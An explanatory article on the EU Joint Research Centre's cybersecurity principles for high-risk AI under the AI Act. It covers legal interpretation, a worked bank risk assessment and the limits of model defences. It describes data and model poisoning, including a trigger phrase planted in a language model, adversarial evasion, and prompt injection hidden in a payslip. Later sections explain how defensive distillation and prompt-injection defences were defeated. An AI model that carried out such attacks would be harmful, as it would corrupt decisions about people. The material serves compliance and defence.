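# The Joint Research Centre's guiding principles on cybersecurity for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

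## What the AI Act requires and what the report is

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places its strictest product requirements on high-risk AI systems. These are safety components of regulated products, regulated products themselves, or systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and policing. One requirement is cybersecurity, which means that a high-risk system must withstand attempts by outsiders to change what it does.

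In September 2023, while the law was still being negotiated, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, published a short report on how to meet that requirement. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* contains four guiding principles for the companies that build high-risk AI systems and the bodies that draft technical standards.

### High-risk AI systems as products

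The Act works much like EU law on lifts, toys or medical devices, which sets out what a product must achieve and requires the manufacturer to show that it does so before selling it. For AI, the provider is responsible, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The provider designs the system to meet the requirements, writes the technical documentation and takes the system through a conformity assessment, which verifies compliance. Some providers may do this assessment themselves, while others need an independent body. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, and the system may be sold throughout the Union. The European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), already contained all of this, and the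 adopted Act keeps it.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. Software that reads medical scans is a typical case. The second is through the areas of use listed in Annex III, including biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. In both cases the provider must meet the same requirements, set out in Articles 8 to 15. These cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight and, in Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

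### The cybersecurity requirement, clause by clause

Two paragraphs of Article 15 matter here, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the adopted text of both. Article 15(1), the general rule, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that are accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, and that stay at that level throughout their lifecycle. It sets no number or threshold. Because the requirement covers the whole lifecycle, the design has to allow for attacks that come years after the sale.

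Article 15(5) deals only with cybersecurity and has three parts. The first requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. For example, an attacker could alter a hiring tool's outputs by changing its ranking, or its performance by flooding it with requests until it stalls. The Act does not define "unauthorised third party", which makes some cases hard to classify. A job applicant who hides white text in a CV to raise its score is still entitled to submit a CV. It seems sensible to treat the manipulation as the unauthorised act, but the wording leaves room for argument.

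The Act limits this duty by requiring that the technical solutions be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The law firm Lewis Silkin reads this as an element of proportionality. This requirement is also the main basis in the Act's text for the JRC's view that compliance starts with a security risk assessment.

The closing part deals with AI-specific vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that come from the use of an AI model. The provider's solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for a series of named attacks. A provider therefore need not defend against an attack that makes no sense for the system in question. The list is not exhaustive, because the measures must "include" the named items and may have to go further. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process,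 is not named, but "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" is broad enough to cover it.

The recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, are not legally binding but help courts and authorities interpret the law. According to Recital 76 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), attackers may target assets specific to AI systems, such as training data and trained models, or the system's other digital assets and the underlying computing infrastructure. Providers should therefore take suitable measures, "such as security controls", and take account of that infrastructure as appropriate. This means Article 15 covers conventional security problems, such as stolen administrator passwords, as well as AI-specific ones, such as poisoned training data.

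Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but it does not mention cybersecurity. Providers therefore need technical standards to judge whether their level of cybersecurity is high enough, and those standards are late.

### Attacks and accidents

The Act treats robustness separately in Article 15(4), which concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Recital 75 adds unexpected situations and gives as one remedy a fail-safe plan, a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when something is wrong. Unlike cybersecurity threats, these problems involve no intent to harm. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), a joint legal and technical analysis, also separates robustness from cybersecurity by whether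 the cause is adversarial.

Robustness and cybersecurity problems may look the same in their effects, and may even stem from the same weakness in the model. Suppose a model that reads X-rays misses a fracture. The provider has a robustness problem if a worn detector added noise to the image, and a cybersecurity problem if an intruder altered the pixels. The difference matters in testing, because a model that copes well with random noise can still fail against an attacker who searches for the distortion that does the most damage.

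The Act names five items in its list of AI-specific vulnerabilities.

| Term in Article 15(5) | Meaning | Example | In the 2021 proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates the training data, so that the model learns something false | Someone slips mislabelled scans into a hospital's collection, and the model learns to overlook one type of tumour | Yes |
| Model poisoning | An attacker manipulates a pre-trained component that the provider then uses in training | A provider builds a hiring tool on a downloaded language model in which someone has planted a trigger phrase that raises any applicant's score | No |
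| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An attacker leaves the model alone and crafts an input that makes it err | A wanted person wears patterned glasses, and a face-recognition system fails to match the face to a watchlist | Yes, without the term "model evasion" |
| Confidentiality attacks | An attacker extracts information about the training data or the model | Someone queries a credit-scoring model many times and works out whether a certain person's record was in its training data | No |
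| Model flaws | The model has a weakness that an attacker can exploit | A document checker has learned to trust a logo in the corner, so a forger need only copy the logo | Yes |

Two of these fit poorly in Article 15(5). The Act lists "model flaws" among attacks, although they are not attacks, and does not define them. The last row of the table is therefore an interpretation, and a narrower or wider one is possible. Confidentiality attacks fit poorly because the opening duty concerns attempts to *alter* a system's use, outputs or performance, and someone who only extracts information from a model alters none of these. However, Recital 76 also covers attempts to compromise a system's "security properties", and it mentions membership inference, the attack in the credit-scoring example. A provider would therefore be unwise to leave out such attacks based on the opening words alone.

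### From the 2021 proposal to the adopted text

The JRC report analyses the Commission's April 2021 proposal, in which the cybersecurity paragraph was Article 15(4) and the matching recital was number 51. Readers applying the report today need to know what has changed since that proposal.

Some of the changes widen the range of attacks covered. The European Commission's proposal listed data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. The legislators added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks to the list, and membership inference to the recital. Model poisoning matters a good deal in practice because many providers now build on models trained by others and cannot inspect the training data. The duty in the proposal covered attempts to alter a system's "use or performance", and the adopted text adds attempts to alter its outputs.

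The 2021 proposal required measures "to prevent and control for" attacks, and the legislators added detecting, responding to and resolving them. A provider that hardens a model before release and then stops monitoring it might have satisfied the proposal, but it would have trouble showing how it would detect an attack, as the adopted version requires.

A less obvious change is in the wording on robustness. The 2021 draft said that systems "shall be resilient" to both errors and attacks. The adopted text softens this to "as resilient as possible" for errors, but not for attacks. Read literally, the law is stricter about attacks than about accidents, and the provider's only relief is the clause on appropriateness. This makes a question that the JRC report raised about the 2021 draft more pressing, which is what happens when nobody knows how to make a certain kind of model resilient.

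Other edits make little difference. Article 15(1) of the proposal tied the appropriate level of cybersecurity to the system's intended purpose. The Act drops those words, but Article 8 applies the same consideration to all the requirements. The Act also keeps the two features on which the JRC's legal argument depends. The requirement still applies to the AI system, and the solutions must still suit the risks.

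The report could not take account of these edits because of when it was published. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 24 November 2023, gives the dates of the trilogues, the three-way negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. The report came out between the second trilogue, on 18 July 2023, and the third, on 2 and 3 October. Article 15 is not among the articles on which the negotiators provisionally agreed at those two meetings.

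### The JRC report

The European Commission's catalogue lists the report as JRC134461, published on 11 September 2023. Its authors came from the JRC and from DG CONNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy. They wrote mainly for providers and for standards bodies, which had to turn a few lines of law into technical specifications. They concentrated on machine learning, in which a system learns from data, because most of the attacks named in the Act target machine-learning models.

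Their four principles are:

1. The cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, and not directly to the AI model, the trained component that turns inputs into outputs and is only one part of the system.
2. To comply, a provider must carry out a security risk assessment that takes account of the system's design, identifies the risks and leads to the measures needed against them.
3. Securing an AI system takes an integrated and continuous approach, in which the provider combines proven cybersecurity practice with controls made for AI.
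4. The state of the art for securing AI models has limits, which measures elsewhere in the system can often offset, but for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies compliance may not be feasible.

The fourth principle ends bluntly for an official publication. Product law prohibits the sale of a system that cannot comply.

The report is not binding. It carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily state the Commission's position, and following it gives a provider no legal protection. It has some informal authority because staff of the department that handled the AI Act proposal helped write it, and because it was written early, when standards bodies had little other guidance.

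The report is also a conceptual analysis, based on the draft law and existing knowledge about AI security. It includes no experiments or attacks on systems. This hardly matters for the first two principles, since anyone can check them against the wording of Article 15. The fourth is an empirical claim about what defenders can and cannot do, so it needs support from outside the report, including research published after 2023.

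### When the requirement applies

No provider has to meet Article 15 yet. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas of Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both, chiefly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

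Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The date that counts is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market, so a recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 may stay on sale unchanged without ever meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

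The amending law does not change the text of Article 15, but it changes how far the article applies, mostly for AI in regulated products. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit individual requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where a product law in Section A of Annex I already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. A new Article 42(3) repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, that compliance with that Act can count as compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

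Article 15 does not apply directly to machinery, because the European Union moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act has no direct application. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of an AI-controlled industrial robot, for example, will find the cybersecurity requirement in that regulation, but the Commission has not yet adopted the wording.

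## Assessing the security risks of the whole system

The JRC's first principle is that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system. The JRC illustrates this with a computer-vision system and a chatbot. A computer-vision system needs a camera or an image archive, software that crops and scales the images before they reach the model, and a program that acts on the result. A chatbot needs a page where people type, and it usually has filters that check the language model's inputs and outputs.

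Attackers may get in through any of these parts, but many of the parts can also block attacks. Someone who swaps the images in a hospital's archive can cause a false diagnosis even if the model has no flaws. A chatbot whose model is easily tricked into following malicious instructions may still be safe if a filter catches them, or if the chatbot has no access to anything worth stealing. Testing only the model would misjudge the system's security in both cases. Providers may therefore compensate for a weak model elsewhere in the design, but good test results for the model alone do not prove compliance.

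### The two levels of risk assessment

The JRC's second principle calls for a security risk assessment. The JRC places this assessment under the wider risk management system that Article 9 of the Act also requires.

The wider assessment covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether they come from an attack, a programming error or a careless user. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out the steps:

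1. The provider identifies and analyses the known and foreseeable risks of the system's intended use.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 9 does not mention attacks, but an attack with an obvious motive is surely foreseeable.
3. It evaluates any further risks that emerge from data collected after the sale.
4. It adopts measures against the risks. Removing or reducing them by design comes first, as far as that is technically feasible. Mitigation follows for risks that the provider cannot eliminate, along with information and, where appropriate, training for the organisations that use the system.

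The provider repeats these steps throughout the system's life. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

The security risk assessment deals only with attackers and goes into far more technical detail than the Article 9 risk management. The provider maps the system's architecture and the setting where people will use it, lists what an attacker might want to reach, and works out how they could get in. It then estimates how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do. For the harm estimate, it can take much from the Article 9 work, which has already established who suffers when the system goes wrong. A company that must also run risk management under another EU law may combine that process with the Article 9 one.

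The last step is to translate the requirement on the system into requirements for its components. For example, "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" is too general for a database engineer to implement, but it can be translated into "only verified loan records enter the training data", which is specific enough.

A system's legal risk class and its cybersecurity risk can differ widely, because the class depends on the system's use and the harm it could do, while the cybersecurity risk also depends on who can access it. The JRC's example is a high-risk system that runs locally and whose inputs an adversary cannot control. Inputs crafted to fool the model are then a minor concern, even if an error could kill someone. The provider still has to do the assessment to show that an adversary cannot control the inputs. Running the system locally also does not protect against training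 data that someone poisoned before installation.

The JRC report does not include its own scoring method or a threshold above which a risk is too high. Providers have to choose both, at least until a standard is finished. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, contains a risk procedure.

### One credit-scoring model in two settings

Suppose a bank develops a model that scores loan applicants. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so the bank will have to meet Article 15 as a provider. All the scores in this example are invented.

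In the first setting, bank staff run the model on records the bank already holds. In the second, anyone can fill in a public web form, and the system returns a score at once. In both, the bank later retrains the model on the loans it has made.

The bank scores each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and multiplies the two scores. Impact means harm to people, such as a wrongful refusal, an unaffordable loan or exposed financial data. The bank's own losses do not count, because the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The bank decides that any risk with a combined score of 8 or more needs a specific requirement.

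| Asset | Threat | Internal use | Web form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | An applicant tries out false details until the score rises | 2 × 3 = 6 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Training data | Someone plants false records, and the model learns to mark down a group of people | 2 × 5 = 10 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Past borrowers' privacy | Someone sends many queries to find out whose records the bank used in training | 1 × 4 = 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
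| Server and model file | An intruder with a stolen administrator password alters the model | 2 × 5 = 10 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Customer records | An employee edits a record before scoring | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Availability | Someone floods the system with requests | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

Three threats reach the bank's threshold when the system is used internally, and five when it is on the web. The example holds impact constant, so the difference comes from access. On the web, an applicant can raise the stated income, resubmit the form and see how the score changes. When the system is internal, the same applicant can only make small changes to their own record, for instance by moving money between accounts.

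The dishonest employee is a bigger threat in the internal setting and is harder to classify in law. Article 15(5) covers "unauthorised third parties", and an employee with a valid login may not be one. The bank should still keep the threat in its assessment, because an employee's abuse of access is foreseeable misuse under Article 9.

From these scores the bank derives what each component must achieve.

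| Component | Requirement in internal use | Requirement for the web form |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The bank can trace every edit of a record to a person | Unverified details cannot raise a score, and nobody can try out dozens of variants |
| Training data | Only verified loan records enter the data | The same, including for loans that began on the web |
| Model | None specific to security | Small changes in the input move the score only within a set limit, and scores do not reveal who was in the training data |
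| Output | None specific to security | Applicants see no more detail than they need |
| Server | A stolen password alone does not give access to the model | The same, and the service keeps running during a flood of requests |

The model and its weaknesses are the same in both columns, but it needs its own security requirement only on the web. The bank could relax that requirement by changing another component. If the form took income and debts only from an official register, the likelihood of false details might fall from 5 to 2 and the product from 15 to 6, which is below the threshold.

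The risk scores are useful mainly for setting priorities. A near-certain nuisance and a very unlikely disaster both score 5. Raising the threshold from 8 to 10 would drop the employee and the flood from the list, and neither Article 15 nor the JRC report explains how to choose between the two thresholds. Testing needs more precise criteria, because Article 9 requires the provider to set metrics and probabilistic thresholds beforehand. For example, the bank might specify that a 5% change in stated income may shift the model's score by more than ten points in at most one test case in a thousand.

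### Whether each component needs its own assessment

Nolte and colleagues cite the JRC report when they describe what an AI system consists of, and they agree that Article 15 regulates systems. However, they argue that one unified assessment is not enough, because the closing part of Article 15(5) is binding and refers to training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model. A provider must therefore assess at least these components individually, then aggregate the results to assess the whole system.

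Nolte and colleagues' reading conflicts with the JRC's less than it seems to. Under both, the provider examines components and reaches a conclusion about the system. The JRC derives the requirements for components from the system's risk assessment, so a component that poses no relevant risk may need none. Nolte and colleagues hold that the law itself requires components to be assessed individually. Article 15(5) weakens their case because the words "where appropriate" let a provider leave out pointless measures. But a provider can hardly know that a measure is unnecessary without examining the component.

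The two readings would seriously conflict only if every component had to pass on its own, because a strong component could then no longer make up for a weak one. Nolte and colleagues do not require this, and they leave open how to aggregate the results. Aggregating separate results can miss risks that arise only from a combination of components. For example, a form that shows an exact score and allows unlimited attempts lets an applicant find out which lies work. Showing the score is harmless if each applicant has one attempt, and unlimited attempts are fairly harmless if the form shows no score. Nolte and colleagues mention interdependencies between technical solutions as a challenge for any such evaluation. A careful provider would record a result for each component and then assess the system as a whole, which would satisfy both readings.

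They also propose a test for deciding which vulnerabilities are AI-specific, a term the Act does not define. The provider imagines replacing the AI model with a non-AI one, such as a set of rules written by experts. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. The planted training records count as AI-specific because handwritten rules have no training data. The stolen password does not, because an intruder could also use it to alter handwritten rules.

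The test gives no clear answer for an applicant who tries out false details, because people can also probe a handwritten scorecard and may find its cut-off points quite easily. However, the scorecard would not have the odd combination of inputs that raises the score for no sensible reason. The test therefore works best on narrowly described vulnerabilities. Whether a vulnerability is labelled AI-specific matters little in any case, because Nolte and colleagues treat AI-specific vulnerabilities as a subset of system vulnerabilities, which Article 15(5) also covers.

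### What level of security is appropriate

The bank's threshold of 8 stands in for what the Act calls "an appropriate level" of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues interpret this phrase through Article 9, under which the provider need not remove every risk, but the residual risk, which remains once the measures are in place, must be acceptable. They argue that the law cannot require complex models to be completely resistant, because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to the defences they meet. The appropriate level also depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the provider has to balance security against the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy.

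Technical solutions must also suit the "relevant circumstances", another term the Act does not define. Nolte and colleagues distinguish a narrow reading, which covers only circumstances important for the purpose at hand, from a broad one, which covers everything known or foreseeable that may affect cybersecurity. This broad reading draws on Article 13, which requires the instructions for use to mention such circumstances. Under the broad reading, if a web form were already planned when staff began using the model internally, the bank would have to take that plan into account.

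Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, but does not use that phrase for attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must do their utmost about errors, which are mostly within their control, and slightly less about attacks, which are not. That makes practical sense, but the wording equally supports the opposite reading, that the phrase softens the duty about errors and leaves a stricter one about attacks.

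The guiding principles explain how a provider can reason about the appropriate level of cybersecurity, but they do not set that level. They make it depend on what risk is acceptable, and Article 9 does not say how to determine that or who decides. In practice the provider judges first, and an assessment body or an authority may later disagree.

### Building on another company's model

The JRC wrote about a proposal that regulated only AI systems. The adopted Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies build into their own products. Principle 1 still holds for Article 15, but it no longer describes the whole Act.

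Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model has cybersecurity requirements of its own only if it poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to test them adversarially and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page. The Act sets no robustness requirement for any general-purpose model, as Nolte and colleagues point out.

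They also ask whether "adequate" in Article 55 sets a lower standard than "appropriate" in Article 15. The two terms probably mean the same. English dictionaries say "adequate" can mean just good enough, but the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use one word for both terms, and all language versions of EU law are equally authentic.

Even so, Article 55 does little to help a company that builds a high-risk system on such a model. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists the concerns behind the duty, including leaks, theft of the model, unauthorised access and the circumvention of safety measures. A model provider can fully secure its servers and still sell a model that misjudges a loan application when the applicant hides an instruction in an uploaded payslip. A high-risk system that contains a general-purpose model must itself meet Article 15.

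The company building the system therefore needs to know how the model behaves under attack. *Article 53* (European Commission) requires providers of general-purpose models to give such companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. *Annex XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, input formats, licence and the type and origin of its training data. It does not list known vulnerabilities or the results of adversarial tests. For models with systemic risk, *Annex XI* (2024) includes evaluation results and descriptions of adversarial testing in the documentation that authorities can request.

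A company can argue that the general duty goes beyond the minimum list, because the company cannot comply with Article 15 without knowing the model's weaknesses. The supplier can answer that its trade secrets are protected. Suppliers of open-source models do not have to provide this documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk.

Article 25, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies that the article names. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. This is odd in practice, since a provider that downloads a model from a public website usually has nobody to sign an agreement with.

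A separate rule applies when a company turns another firm's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example when a bank uses a general chatbot to rank loan applicants. The original provider must help the company, and since the amendment this duty expressly covers technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the provider has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so the bank should read the terms of use first.

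It is still unclear how much a supplier must reveal under a written agreement. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, suggests that suppliers might disclose possible vulnerabilities and existing safeguards, and share patches when they become available. A buyer may reasonably ask for more information about components that have a greater effect on the system's risks. Because attackers could exploit such details, Schnurr would let suppliers give the most sensitive ones to an authority or a trusted third party instead of the buyer. Article 25 does not currently provide for either option.

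Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and would generally let suppliers rule out high-risk use of their products. Neither limit is in Article 25(4). Both would suit Apple and Microsoft, which sell such components and are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to. But the first limit also has a practical reason behind it. A bank that buys a chatbot may not know which company supplied the underlying model, so it could not sign an agreement with that company. Schnurr would have each supplier obtain the information from its own supplier and pass it on.

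If the bank modifies or fine-tunes the general-purpose model, it does not automatically take on all the duties of a model provider, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It is still responsible for its high-risk system. If the supplier discloses too little, the bank has to test the model through whatever access it has and assume in its risk assessment that some attacks on the model will succeed.

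## Combining security controls, and the limits of securing AI models

After a security risk assessment sets requirements for each component, the provider must choose controls, the measures that meet them. The JRC's third principle is to combine conventional controls, which any software may use, with AI-specific ones, which protect models or their data. Neither kind is enough alone. An intruder with an administrator's password can replace even the most robust model, and a firewall won't stop a loan applicant from submitting a well-formed application full of false details.

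The JRC builds on two established ideas from software security. Security in depth means protecting a system with several layers of controls, so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system. Security by design means considering security from the first design decisions instead of adding it to a finished product. The bank in the credit-scoring example could do this by designing its system to take applicants' income from an official register.

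Security work continues for as long as the system is in use. The bank would check loan records before training, test its model with simulated attacks before release and log requests afterwards. It would repeat the tests after each retraining, because retraining can introduce new weaknesses.

### Similar guidance from ENISA and Spain

Three months before the JRC report, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), which also recommends treating AI security as an addition to an organisation's existing security work. Its three layers are general cybersecurity, AI-specific practices and practices for a particular sector, such as energy or health. These layers are sets of practices to adopt, whereas the layers in security in depth are successive barriers to an attacker. The framework is also broader than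 Article 15(5), because it counts bias and lack of fairness as threats even when no attacker causes them.

Spain's AI supervisory agency has a more practical guideline, also non-binding, that leaves general cybersecurity aside and concentrates on AI-specific measures (AESIA, 2025). Under the guideline, the provider lists the system's assets and everyone who interacts with them, identifies the vulnerabilities, applies controls and reviews them periodically. In one worked example, the provider of a workplace attendance system scans for vulnerabilities at every release and whenever it adds training data. It also carries out an internal review every quarter and commissions an external audit every year, although Article 15 does not set intervals for such checks.

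AESIA also interprets "unauthorised third party" to include insiders who act outside their role and legitimate users who use the system for illicit purposes. On that reading, the cybersecurity requirement covers the bank employee who edits a customer's record before scoring.

### Controls on the model

The JRC's examples of controls at model level are adversarial training and knowledge distillation.

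In adversarial training, developers attack the model as they train it, searching for small changes to an input that make it err and training it to give the right answer anyway. For example, they might train a medical model on a scan altered to hide a tumour but still labelled "tumour". This gives partial protection, mainly against the kinds of changes the developers searched for. They also have to keep generating new attacks during training. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that training on a fixed set of attacks quickly fails against attackers who adapt.

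Even when adversarial training is done properly, models still make many errors under attack. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), a small image classifier used as a baseline, trained with a standard form of adversarial training, got 46.46% of images right under a standard set of attacks. Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the provider has to weigh it against the Act's accuracy requirement.

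Knowledge distillation began as a way to make models smaller. A large "teacher" model labels each training example with probabilities, such as an 80% chance that a handwritten digit is a 7 and a 20% chance that it is a 1, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce them. In 2016 a group led by Nicolas Papernot proposed a variant called defensive distillation, in which the student is as large as the teacher. They hoped that learning from probabilities would make the student harder to fool with small changes to its input. At first the defence worked very well, and an existing attack on a network that reads handwritten digits succeeded less than 1% of the time. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped a second known attack.

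That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that the protection was an illusion. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities p. Defensive distillation divides the raw scores by a constant T, called the temperature, during training:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

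When the network is in use, T goes back to 1, but the raw scores stay about T times larger, because training made them larger to offset the division. For example, with two classes and T = 100, the distilled network has scores of 300 and 0 where an ordinary one has 3 and 0. The ordinary network gives the favoured class a probability of 95.3%, and a slight change to the image that lowers the 3 to 2.9 reduces this to 94.8%. In the distilled network, the same change lowers 300 to 290, and the probability stays at practically 100%. An attacker searching for the pixels that matter therefore gets no useful signal, although the change needed to fool the network is no larger than before.

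Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again and made two other small changes to the existing attack. The modified attack fooled the distilled network on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. It also succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, although they had tuned it for distilled ones. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), presented three new attacks that succeeded on 100% of images, with or without distillation. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade the defence and proposed a modified version of it.

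Researchers still use distillation in security, but for another purpose. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes passing robustness from an adversarially trained teacher to a smaller student. According to research cited in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026), the protection comes from adversarial training, and distillation is an efficient way to transfer it. The JRC's example is therefore valid only when distillation is combined with adversarial training. A provider that distils an ordinary model as a security control probably gains very little protection.

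### Controls around the model

The JRC gives access control and input sanitisation as examples of system-level controls. Access control determines who may use or change each part of the system. The bank could allow only two engineers to replace the model file and only identified customers to request a score. This protects the training data and the model well against outsiders, unless someone steals a login. It does little against people who are entitled to use the system, including an attacker who applies through a public web form.

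Input sanitisation means checking and cleaning inputs before they reach the model. A form can reject a negative income or a future date of birth, but it will accept false information that is plausible, such as an income of €48,000 that the applicant does not earn.

Sanitisation is weaker still for free text. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine set-ups, from no defence to every defence combined, on a chatbot with secrets in its instructions. One defence combined fixed rules for suspicious phrases with a language model that screened for attacks. It failed after 39 rounds of ten attempts each, sooner than any other defence in the long test.

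### Model evasion on the public web form

Model evasion was among the highest risks in the bank's assessment. On the bank's public web form, it means that an applicant tries out false details until the score rises. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in 200 plausible sets of false details exploits a quirk in the model and secures a loan. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An applicant who uses a script to make 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of success. If the bank verifies each applicant's identity and allows three applications a year, the chance falls to 1.5%, although each attempt is still as likely to fool the model.

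The bank needs more layers of security because attackers can get around the limit on attempts by working together or practising elsewhere. A group of 100 people with three attempts each has a 78% chance of finding a way through, which they can then share. Inputs crafted against one model also often fool another, as Carlini and Wagner showed for image classifiers, so an applicant might search for weaknesses in a home-made credit model and then need only one attempt at the bank.

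| Layer | What it achieves | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check and three applications a year | Lower likelihood, because each person has few attempts | Groups, and people who practise on another model |
| Income and debts taken from an official register | Lower likelihood, because the most useful lies never reach the model | False details that no register holds, such as the purpose of the loan |
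| Applicants see the decision but no score | Lower likelihood, because each attempt reveals less | Groups that compare many decisions |
| An employee reviews unusual applications | Lower likelihood, because some attacks fail before the bank pays out | Convincing lies and hurried reviews |
| Low ceiling on loans granted automatically | Less harm, because nobody gets a large unaffordable loan this way | Many small loans |
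| Monitoring for clusters of similar applications | Less harm, because the bank can close the gap sooner | Loans granted before anyone notices |

If the register stops 90% of attacks and the reviewer stops half of the rest, 5% remain. This calculation holds only if the layers fail for different reasons. Two fraud filters trained on the same data will probably miss the same lies, so the second adds little protection. Layers also inconvenience honest applicants, since someone who mistypes the purpose of a loan uses up one of three attempts.

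### Why newer models are harder to secure

The JRC's fourth principle concerns the limits of the state of the art, by which the JRC means generally accepted practice rather than the latest research. The JRC divides machine learning into traditional machine learning, deep learning, and the newest, very large models, such as those behind chatbots.

Traditional models are often simple enough to inspect. If the bank scores applicants with logistic regression on 20 details from a form, an engineer can calculate how far an extra €1,000 of income moves the score and rule out strange jumps. A deep neural network may have millions of parameters and take in a million pixels, any of which an attacker can alter. Nobody can test all the combinations or tell from the parameters why the network produces a particular output. The largest models are harder still to secure because they accept almost any text,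 they perform tasks that their developers never specified, and their training data is too vast to check by hand. Defenders have also had less time to study them.

These difficulties explain the JRC's warning that some high-risk systems may be unable to comply. The report's abstract in the European Commission's online repository ends with this warning, while the abstract in the PDF adds an exception for systems designed with new controls "of proven effectiveness". A reader of the repository version could conclude that the Act excludes certain technologies altogether. Under the PDF version, existing techniques are not enough, but a provider may still comply by developing better ones. The PDF version is more useful to cite, although it raises the question of what counts as proof, since defensive distillation also once had excellent test results.

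### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Nine years after the work on distillation, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran a similar exercise on 12 published defences for language models. Some add protective instructions, others train the model on known attacks, and others use a separate filter or a hidden signal to detect tampering. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of these defences, usually after testing them against fixed collections of attacks or generic automated ones.

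Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt to each defence, using automated methods and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of attacks then succeeded. The success rate against one defence rose from 2% on a standard benchmark to 96%.

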